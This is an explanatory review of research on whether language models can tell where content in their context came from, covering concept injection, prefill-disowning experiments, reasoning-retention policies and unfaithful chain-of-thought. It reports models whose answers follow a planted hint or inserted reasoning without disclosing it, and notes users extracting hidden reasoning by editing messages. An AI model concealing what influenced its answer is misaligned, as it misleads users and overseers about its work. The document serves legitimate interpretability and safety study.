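h′ = h + αv

A hidden state h at some layer can be changed to h + αv, where v is a direction that stands for a feature or concept and α sets the strength of the change. If h is (3, 1), v is (0, 1) and α is 2, the new hidden state is (3, 3), and the later layers compute from that state.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions in a model's hidden states that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many candidate features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

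Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them showed this pattern for all four kinds of name. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then tested steering on the chat version of the smaller model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when this feature was turned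 up.

These pushes were about twice the size of the hidden states, so they show what effects the features can have but not how large those effects usually are. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers removed the unknown-name direction from the model, which is better evidence of the features' ordinary role. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features resemble the familiarity that made people mistake a name they had read the day before for a famous one. They indicate whether the model can recall something about a name, but not where a particular fact came from. If a user writes that Wilson Brown was born in Leeds, an active unknown-name feature could help the model work out that the birthplace came from the message, because it had nothing to recall about him. If the message gives LeBron James's birthplace, the model could have got it from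 the message or from its training.

Familiarity can also mislead a model about what it knows. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic case study found that the mechanism for deciding whether a model knows a name appears to operate separately from the one that retrieves the facts. A model could therefore treat a name as known but have no facts to retrieve, which would explain the invented answers about Wilson Brown. The two mechanisms are not fully independent in Gemma 2, because the unknown-name feature also weakened the attention that carries facts from the name to the end of the prompt.

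In 2024, Minder and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal states that controls whether it answers from the prompt or from memory. They gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, and told them either to follow it or to answer from what they already knew. In each of three model families, they found a single direction at one layer that could switch the model between the two. Later work on entropy neurons searched for other parts of a model that influence this choice and found small effects. The direction affects which source a model uses, but it may not affect whether the model can name that source.

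### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed models' hidden states and then questioned the models about the changes. Anthropic published the paper in October 2025, and it appeared as a preprint in January 2026. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, using a method called concept injection. To get a direction for the concept "bread", he recorded the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for the same request about other words. He could then add this direction to the model's hidden states while it did something unrelated.

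In the basic experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

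The order of the answer matters because a steered model tends to write about the injected concept. After a few sentences, it could infer the injection from its own text, as an outside reader could. A model that reports an injection before it mentions the concept must be using something in its hidden states.

The result depended on the strength of the injection and on how the question was asked. Weak injections went undetected, and strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or lose track of the question. In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed one.

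Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found that they did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model also did not seem to claim detections just so it could talk about the concept. The success rate was still 18% when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

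### A concept and a text in the same place

Another experiment comes closer to reality monitoring. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept into the hidden states at the sentence's tokens. He asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. The experiment used 50 sentence-concept pairs. A judge model compared the named word with a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

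All the models performed well above chance on the two tasks together, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected concept did not overwrite the sentence, and the models did not report it as part of the text. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was the same as in the basic experiment.

The questions in Lindsey's experiment, however, told the model which kind of content to report. In a reality monitoring test, a person gets the word "bread" and has to say whether they read it or thought of it. Lindsey suggests that the two instructions may call on different attention heads, such as some in early layers that copy text and others in later layers that pick up more abstract content. A model that keeps its input separate from its other content has the evidence for a source judgement, but Lindsey did not ask the model for one.

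In these experiments a researcher put the concept into the model's hidden states, which never happens in ordinary use. Lindsey therefore also tested whether models can keep a concept in mind when asked to. He told them, for example, to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and compared their hidden states with the direction for that concept. All the models held the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, although most still held it to some degree even then. In Opus 4.1 the concept had faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the words the model wrote. A concept held this way is the closest thing in a model to a word that a person imagines but never says aloud.

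### Disowning a prefilled word

In the prefill experiment, a model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then ran the same conversation with the concept "bread" injected into the hidden states at the sentence before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it found its own explanation so odd that it took the claim back, but Lindsey did not count such cases as disowning the word.

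He repeated this with 50 sentence-word pairs and used two controls. Injecting an unrelated concept at the sentence did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" only after the prefilled word, in the question about whether the model had meant to say it, so the concept had to match the word and come before it. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models showed it to some degree.

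The experiment is the closest known parallel to a person checking a memory for traces of their own mental work. In Johnson and Raye's theory, someone who remembers searching for a word takes this as evidence that the word was theirs. Lindsey in effect planted such a trace by changing the record of what the model had been about to say. He left the conversation itself unchanged, yet the model changed its judgement about who was responsible for the word. As in the word-pair task, the question was whether the model or someone else had supplied the word.

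The trace concerns what the model was going to say, not how much effort it used. Human cognitive operations include effort, which this experiment did not vary. A closer human equivalent of the trace would be remembering that one was about to say "bread".

A model's record is also poorer than a person's because it doesn't directly show whether the model chose a word. The model's hidden states depend on its weights and the text so far, so they are the same whether the software picked the next word from the model's predictions or a developer typed it in. The model can only check how well the word fits its earlier prediction, which doesn't help if a developer prefills exactly the word it was about to produce. A person who was about to say "Hardy" when someone else said it can still remember the other person's voice.

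Lindsey proposes a check of this kind as the simplest explanation, in which some attention heads could compare the word in the text with what earlier hidden states predicted and signal a mismatch. The prefill experiment worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, while the layer that worked best for the other two experiments had no effect in this one. Detecting an injection and disowning a word therefore probably rely on different mechanisms.

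### How models react to inserted text

A model could make the same check without being asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that chat models have largely settled on the topic of an open-ended answer before writing its first word. When the researchers prefilled the start of an answer on a different topic, the models became less certain about the words that followed. The early choice of topic gives a model a plan to compare the text with, and the added uncertainty is a reaction to a mismatch between them.

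The same paper found that models can say when someone has prefilled their response. They do this through a mechanism separate from the reaction, and it becomes active only when the question of prefilling arises. Similarly, a person might hesitate over a sentence in their own notes without concluding that someone else wrote it.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both responses without changing any hidden states. They collected questions on which a model consistently made the same choice, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. They placed this text in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 words or so of its answer, or in an earlier turn. They then recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and, separately, whether it said the text was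 its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the inserted passages, depending on where they were, and never disowned unaltered text. With the most helpful prompt, it disowned 95% of the inserted reasoning. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, and sometimes identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Across all the models, disowning the text and returning to the usual preference were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Further tests suggested that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model disowns the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affects whether it returns to its usual preference.

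In longer transcripts, the models also used misleading cues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if it had ended in success, which suggests that they judged authorship partly by outcome. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags, which the testing software had added by accident, as a sign that a message was not its own, and removing the tags substantially changed the results. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Success and formatting tags are cues in the text that another reader could also use.

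### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Several groups have since repeated the basic injection experiment on models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm in the few dozen trials without an injection. In trials with an injection, Qwen said it had detected something in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama did so in 4% to 32%. They named the right concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

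The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was Llama's most common wrong guess too. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, some of their wrong guesses should have been close to it in meaning.

Detecting an injection and naming the concept also came apart in other tests:

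- The researchers placed the concept word itself in an earlier reply by the model. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.
- When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones later, at about 15 to 43 words.

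Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it was, with the continuing injection sometimes pulling the guess towards the right word. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of introspection, in which people may notice a change in their own thinking and then make up an explanation for it.

Even the detections should be interpreted cautiously, because at many layers Qwen said yes equally often when asked whether another model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of its coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers used in the better settings, however, it said yes more often to the question about its own injection, so the researchers still think part of the effect is real.

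### How a model reports an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found a group of features in the later layers, called gates, that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected concept activates many weaker features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. Together these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

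When the researchers reset the main gates to their usual activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25% of cases. Resetting the gates had much less effect on how often the model could name the concept when the researchers made it assume there had been an injection (a fall from 57.7% to 46.2%). This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming are separate steps.

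The ability to detect injections appears only after chat training. The table compares Gemma before chat training, after chat training, and after the researchers also removed a direction that makes the chat model refuse requests. They suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claimed an injection when there was one | Claimed an injection when there was none |
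|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | about 40% | 42% |
| Chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat version without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Macar and colleagues conclude that the chat model can detect injections better than it shows. The figures in the table also fit a change of criterion, because a measured false-alarm rate of 0% leaves d′ uncertain. If the true rate for the ordinary chat model was 1 in 100, its d′ was about 1.1, and removing the refusal direction raised it to 1.8. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, d′ was already about 1.8, and removing the direction only made the model more willing to say yes. Stronger evidence for their conclusion comes from a single steering vector that they trained to improve the reports. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms.

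Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first detected injections reliably after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary training on example answers was not enough. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, by contrast, training on example answers was enough to make a related model more certain when reading its own text in the assistant's turn. Recognising one's own text by its predictability is therefore probably a different ability from reporting an injection.

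### A general shift towards "yes"

Smaller models may seem to detect injections when they don't. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how far an injection moved its preference from "NO" towards "YES". By this measure, it appeared to detect strong injections in the earliest layer 97% of the time. But the same injections moved its answers about as far on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In one setting, the shift was 3.19 for the question about injections and 3.22 for the control questions. The model initially favoured "NO" by 3.96, so on average it would still have answered "NO" to the question about injections.

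The researchers then asked questions where a general shift towards answering "yes" would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was in. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model could do both tasks only when they injected the concept in the first few layers.

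People who judge an experience by its strength, as in the experiments with faint patterns, would also need some sense of how strong a signal is. But Llama had to compare two disturbances, which does not require detecting that either came from outside. Ordinary attention may be enough for this comparison, since right after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 shifted towards the sentence that contained it.

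### When the prompt explains introspection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, brought the design closer to a memory test. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore answer correctly only by using what its earlier hidden states had retained.

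When the model was asked directly, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt explaining how a model can draw on its earlier hidden states and including the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only 0.8% without one. A signal favouring "yes" was present a few layers before the model's end even when its final answer was "no", which resembles the suppression by gates that Macar and colleagues found.

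Results with other prompts and models make it less clear that the document's content explains the gain. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", combined with meaningless filler text. The explanatory document's effect also varied between models. In the table, 50% is chance.

| Model | Average accuracy without the document | With the document |
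|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |

Some prompts falsely stated that the researchers had retrained the Qwen 32B model's weights, and the model did about as well with these as with prompts that correctly described the injection. It therefore had little information about how it had been altered.

However, the model did retain something specific about the concept. When the researchers gave it a list of nine concepts and read its answer from a late layer, it identified "programming" nearly every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise would not produce this pattern. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such results show only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection.

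### Anomaly or source

The simplest explanation for these detections is that the model detects something unusual and outputs yes. Lindsey considers this possibility. In his experiments, sufficiently strong random directions also produced some reports of injected thoughts, as did concept directions with their signs reversed.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the explanation by altering the prompt instead of the hidden states in some trials. Two of their three models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often classed the altered prompts as injections. When given a separate answer for altered prompts, the models still could not tell the two apart. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection answer.

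This test is closer to reality monitoring than the basic injection experiment, because it tests whether the model can tell if an oddity came from its text or from its internal processing. Similarly, a person might know that a thought was strange without knowing whether they had overheard it or dreamt it. Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injection is evidence of introspection only if the model can also rule out an unusual input. They do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two sources apart.

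The objection is strong for the detection experiments because it explains why models guess "apple", why Qwen did equally well when given a false account of what had happened, and why altered prompts look like injections. It is harder to explain by anomaly alone how models name the injected concept correctly, but the injection makes related words more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything.

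Anomaly detection explains the prefill experiment less well, because an unrelated injection was also an anomaly but did not make Opus 4.1 accept the word "bread". A more specific explanation is that the model checks for a mismatch between the word and its context. The text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so this check must have relied at least partly on the model's earlier hidden states.

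It is less clear what those hidden states represented. Lindsey interprets them as the model's earlier intention to say "bread". But the injection may instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and the model could have worked out only when asked that "bread" was a reasonable word to come to mind. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence. This shows that the injection hadn't replaced the text, but it could still have changed what the sentence seemed to mean. The first explanation is like a person remembering that they had the word ready, and the second is like a person deciding that they would probably have said it. People use both to judge whether a remark was theirs, but only the memory is a record of cognitive operations.

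The evidence also comes from a single laboratory's tests of its own models, with 50 sentence-word pairs and few prompt variations. The follow-up studies focused on detecting injected concepts, so the result that matters most for source judgement has had less independent scrutiny than the 20% detection rate.

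## Whether a model's reasoning text works as a trace of effort

People who remember working something out can take that memory as a sign that the thought was their own, although the experimental evidence for this cue is weaker than the evidence for perceptual detail. The closest visible analogue in a language model is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. In it, a model may restate the question, try an approach, check it and abandon it.

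Reasoning text can serve as a trace of effort only if it records where the answer came from and the model still has it when someone asks about the source. Suppose a student gives a model a multiple-choice physics question with four options and mentions that her professor thinks the answer is C. The model's reasoning arrives at B, notes the professor's view and switches to C. Its answer supports C with a page of physics and doesn't mention the professor. If the student then asks whether the model worked that out itself, only the reasoning text records that the professor's view changed the answer.

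### Whether the reasoning stays in the context window

In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* described a system in which each new turn carried over the earlier messages but discarded the reasoning. By late November, OpenAI had changed the default for its GPT-5.6 family, whose models now receive their earlier reasoning in later turns. Models released before GPT-5.6 still receive only the reasoning from the current turn. GPT-6.1 Sol can also keep earlier reasoning.

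Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, describes a similar division by version. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and also runs them for customers, has a rule that depends on tools. According to its *思考模式* ("Thinking mode"), as of late November 2026, the service keeps earlier reasoning if the request gives the model tools to call, such as a weather lookup, and otherwise ignores it. In the English version from August, *Thinking Mode*, the rule depended partly on whether the model had actually called a tool.

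| Developer | Earlier reasoning stays by default | Earlier reasoning drops out by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | Models released before GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos models up to 5.2 | Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku 4.5 and earlier |
| DeepSeek | Requests with tools | Requests without tools |

Models that normally keep their reasoning can also lose it. OpenAI removes it when a developer switches to another model family or a less capable model and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, when someone edits an earlier message. Anthropic also checks for edits on its newest models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the messages before the reasoning to make Claude print it, and then train another model on the result. An edited conversation now produces an error unless the developer chooses to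 have the model answer without the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which suggests that the model redoes some of the work.

### What a model can tell about its earlier work

If the reasoning stays in the context window, the model can answer the student by reading the line about the professor, which appears just before the answer. This is more like checking a notebook than remembering. Claude gets its full reasoning back, but Anthropic shows users a summary written by a different model, so the student sees less detail than Claude does. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer, which would make it hard for the student to check the model's reply.

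The length of the reasoning is another possible clue, since models tend to write more for harder questions. But developers can set how much effort a model should spend, so a short text may reflect that setting rather than an easy question. If a model writes a long analysis of a document the user supplied, the length reflects real work, but the facts still came from the user.

If the reasoning is removed, the model has only the student's messages and its own answer. It can see that the professor favoured C and that it answered C, but not the text that connected the two. The page of physics looks like the work that led to the answer. A model that relied on that page would probably tell the student, wrongly, that it had worked out the answer itself.

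Compaction removes more. In the simple form that Anthropic recommends, a single message holds the summary and the next instruction, and the model starts again without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic reports that this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most tasks. But the summary covers both the model's conclusions and the user's claims, and it goes into a message with the "user" role, so a model that relied on role markers would attribute all of it to the user. If the summary says only that the answer is C, the mention of the professor is lost too.

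Reasoning that stays in a conversation may also come from another model. On Anthropic's service, Claude Fable 5.2 can read reasoning that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote earlier in the same conversation. If Fable took everything in the assistant's earlier turns as a trace of its own effort, it would wrongly attribute Opus's work to itself.

Each block of Claude's reasoning carries a signature, an encrypted copy that Anthropic uses to verify that Claude wrote it. The signature is a stored label of source, like the altered position numbers, but Anthropic's software checks it without relying on the model's judgement.

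### Hints that the answer leaves out

Even a complete record of a model's reasoning is useful only if the model wrote down what influenced it. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, summarised in *Thought Branches* (2025), found that a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question can change a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* lists several ways this could happen. The hint might lead to reasoning that a model without the hint would see as flawed, add a slight bias to many steps, or act at one point, such as when the model frames the question or weighs the evidence. To tell these apart, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and compare the final answers. If the bias is spread over many steps, each step may look ordinary, and rereading the text would not reveal the hint.

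Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often models mention such hints. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge, each with a misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its reasoning, its answer, both or neither.

In 11.8% of the cases, or about 1,240, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, because a model that would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint had nothing to mention. In more than half of the cases, the answer alone did not reveal the hint. The reasoning and the answer diverged in anywhere from 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

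*Lie to Me* (2026) reports the same gap, which was almost total in three models:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

For these models, the reasoning text usually contains evidence of the hint, so it matters whether the software keeps it. GPT-OSS-120B is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning while the model is calling tools and drop it after the final answer. In an ordinary chat, the model would therefore begin its next turn with the hint in the user's message and an answer that never refers to it. This is an inference from the two sources. The hint experiments measure what models write while answering, and a model might still infer that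 the hint could have influenced its answer if asked later.

Checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint is also a lenient test of whether it shows the answer's source. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me check" and then produce a derivation that ends at C. The model has mentioned the professor but presented the answer as its own work. A later reader, including the model, could not tell whether the derivation would have reached C without the remark.

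The kind of hint also matters. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young found that models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. For the hint types he calls "consistency" and "unethical", models mostly mentioned the hint only in the reasoning (72.2% and 62.7%). *Lie to Me*, however, found that models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. The two results are compatible if models mention a professor's opinion less often overall but repeat it in the answer when they do.

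### Reasoning that someone else planted

Researchers can also put supplied content directly into the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), they used fragments that told the model to leave out something the answer would normally include, and gave a reason. For a question that called for Einstein, one fragment ruled him out because he was human and the writer hated humans. A milder one said that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The extreme version tested whether a model would admit to following a plainly unacceptable reason, and the mild one whether it would stay silent even when the reason seemed harmless. As the title indicates, the fragments affected the answers and the models did not disclose this.

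In this experiment, the trace of effort is false because the researchers wrote the fragment, which reads like a thought and appears where the model's own reasoning goes. The prefill experiments showed that some models can deny writing inserted reasoning when asked who wrote it, but a model that judges only by position will mistake it for its own. Anthropic's signatures make it difficult to plant reasoning through its own service, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can still do it.

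### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Reasoning text can also be the model's own and still not be what produced the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by introducing an error into one step of the reasoning, cutting off everything after it and measuring how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. They measured confidence by the margin between the score for the right answer and the score for the best wrong one:

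drop = (margin with the original reasoning − margin with the altered reasoning) ÷ size of the original margin × 100.

If the margin falls from 2 to 1, the drop is 50%. A drop near 0 means the reasoning made little difference, and a negative drop means the model was more confident after the researchers damaged its reasoning.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on matching brackets, logic problems and arithmetic problems. On arithmetic, the average drop was above 96 for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder, so their answers depended heavily on the written steps. On the logic problems, it was 84.3 for Llama and 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder. For Gemma 2 9B it was −52.5, equivalent to a margin growing from 2 to about 3, although Gemma got 99% of these problems right. Across the tasks, steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of the reasoning had little or negative effect on the answer.

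Gemma's result suggests that it did not need the reasoning to reach its answer, and that the reasoning was more like a justification written afterwards. A person can do the same, for example by deciding to buy a car and then listing reasons. But the damaged reasoning was also shorter, and Gemma may have been more confident because it had less text to process. The models were also small, so the results may not carry over to current reasoning models.

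The problem for source judgement is the reverse of the one with hints. If Gemma reread its reasoning on a logic problem, it would find careful steps and could conclude that it had inferred the answer, when it may have reached it some other way. The amount of work on the page would be misleading, like the page of physics that supported the professor's answer.

### Signals of difficulty inside the model

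Effort could also leave a trace in the model's calculations. One candidate is entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the possible next tokens, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If the model gives one option a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy H is about 0.17 nats. If it gives all four 25%, H is about 1.39 nats. The second case looks more like hesitation, so questions that are hard for a model should tend to have higher entropy.

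The entropy of a model's answer is probably a poor guide to where the answer came from. A model will be almost certain that Kenya is in Africa whether it learned this in training or has just read it in a passage. Reasoning makes entropy even less informative, because once the reasoning text has stated the answer, the model only has to repeat it, so the entropy of the final answer can be low however much work came before. A measure of effort would have to cover the reasoning steps as well as the answer.

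Another candidate is settling depth, the layer after which the model's leading prediction stops changing. A simple guess is that a recalled fact settles early and an inferred one late. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how recalled facts form by asking models which continent a country is in, without supplying the answer. They compared the hidden states for pairs of countries, such as Kenya and China, and separated information identifying the country from information about its continent. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, they changed the country information at different layers to find out at which layers it affected the answer.

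Even this simple recall took place over many layers. Information about the continent built up gradually, and while it was still forming, information about the country began to direct which fact the model retrieved. At later layers, changing the continent information still affected the answer, but changing a general signal for which country to answer about had lost much of its effect. The two stages partly overlapped in Gemma's middle layers, while in Llama the researchers found no sustained range of layers in which the country information directed retrieval.

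A late-settling answer could therefore be a fact that the model was slow to retrieve, and a threshold that worked for one model might fail for another. The study included a separate task in which the prompt supplied the answers, such as "Kenya has marker dax", but the researchers used it to identify and remove the signal for choosing between supplied items. They did not test whether settling depth separates recall from inference or from reading. Ye and colleagues' experiments leave the same question open for entropy, because they measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the model could use its own uncertainty to judge the answer's source.

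A signal of this kind would also have to last until someone asks about the source. When the software drops the reasoning, it also drops the hidden states for those tokens, so in the next turn the model processes its earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it. In the physics example, the model's own work pointed to B, so the model may now assign C a lower probability than when it wrote C. A check based on how predictable the words are could then lead the model to deny writing an answer it did write, and the role marker would be better evidence.
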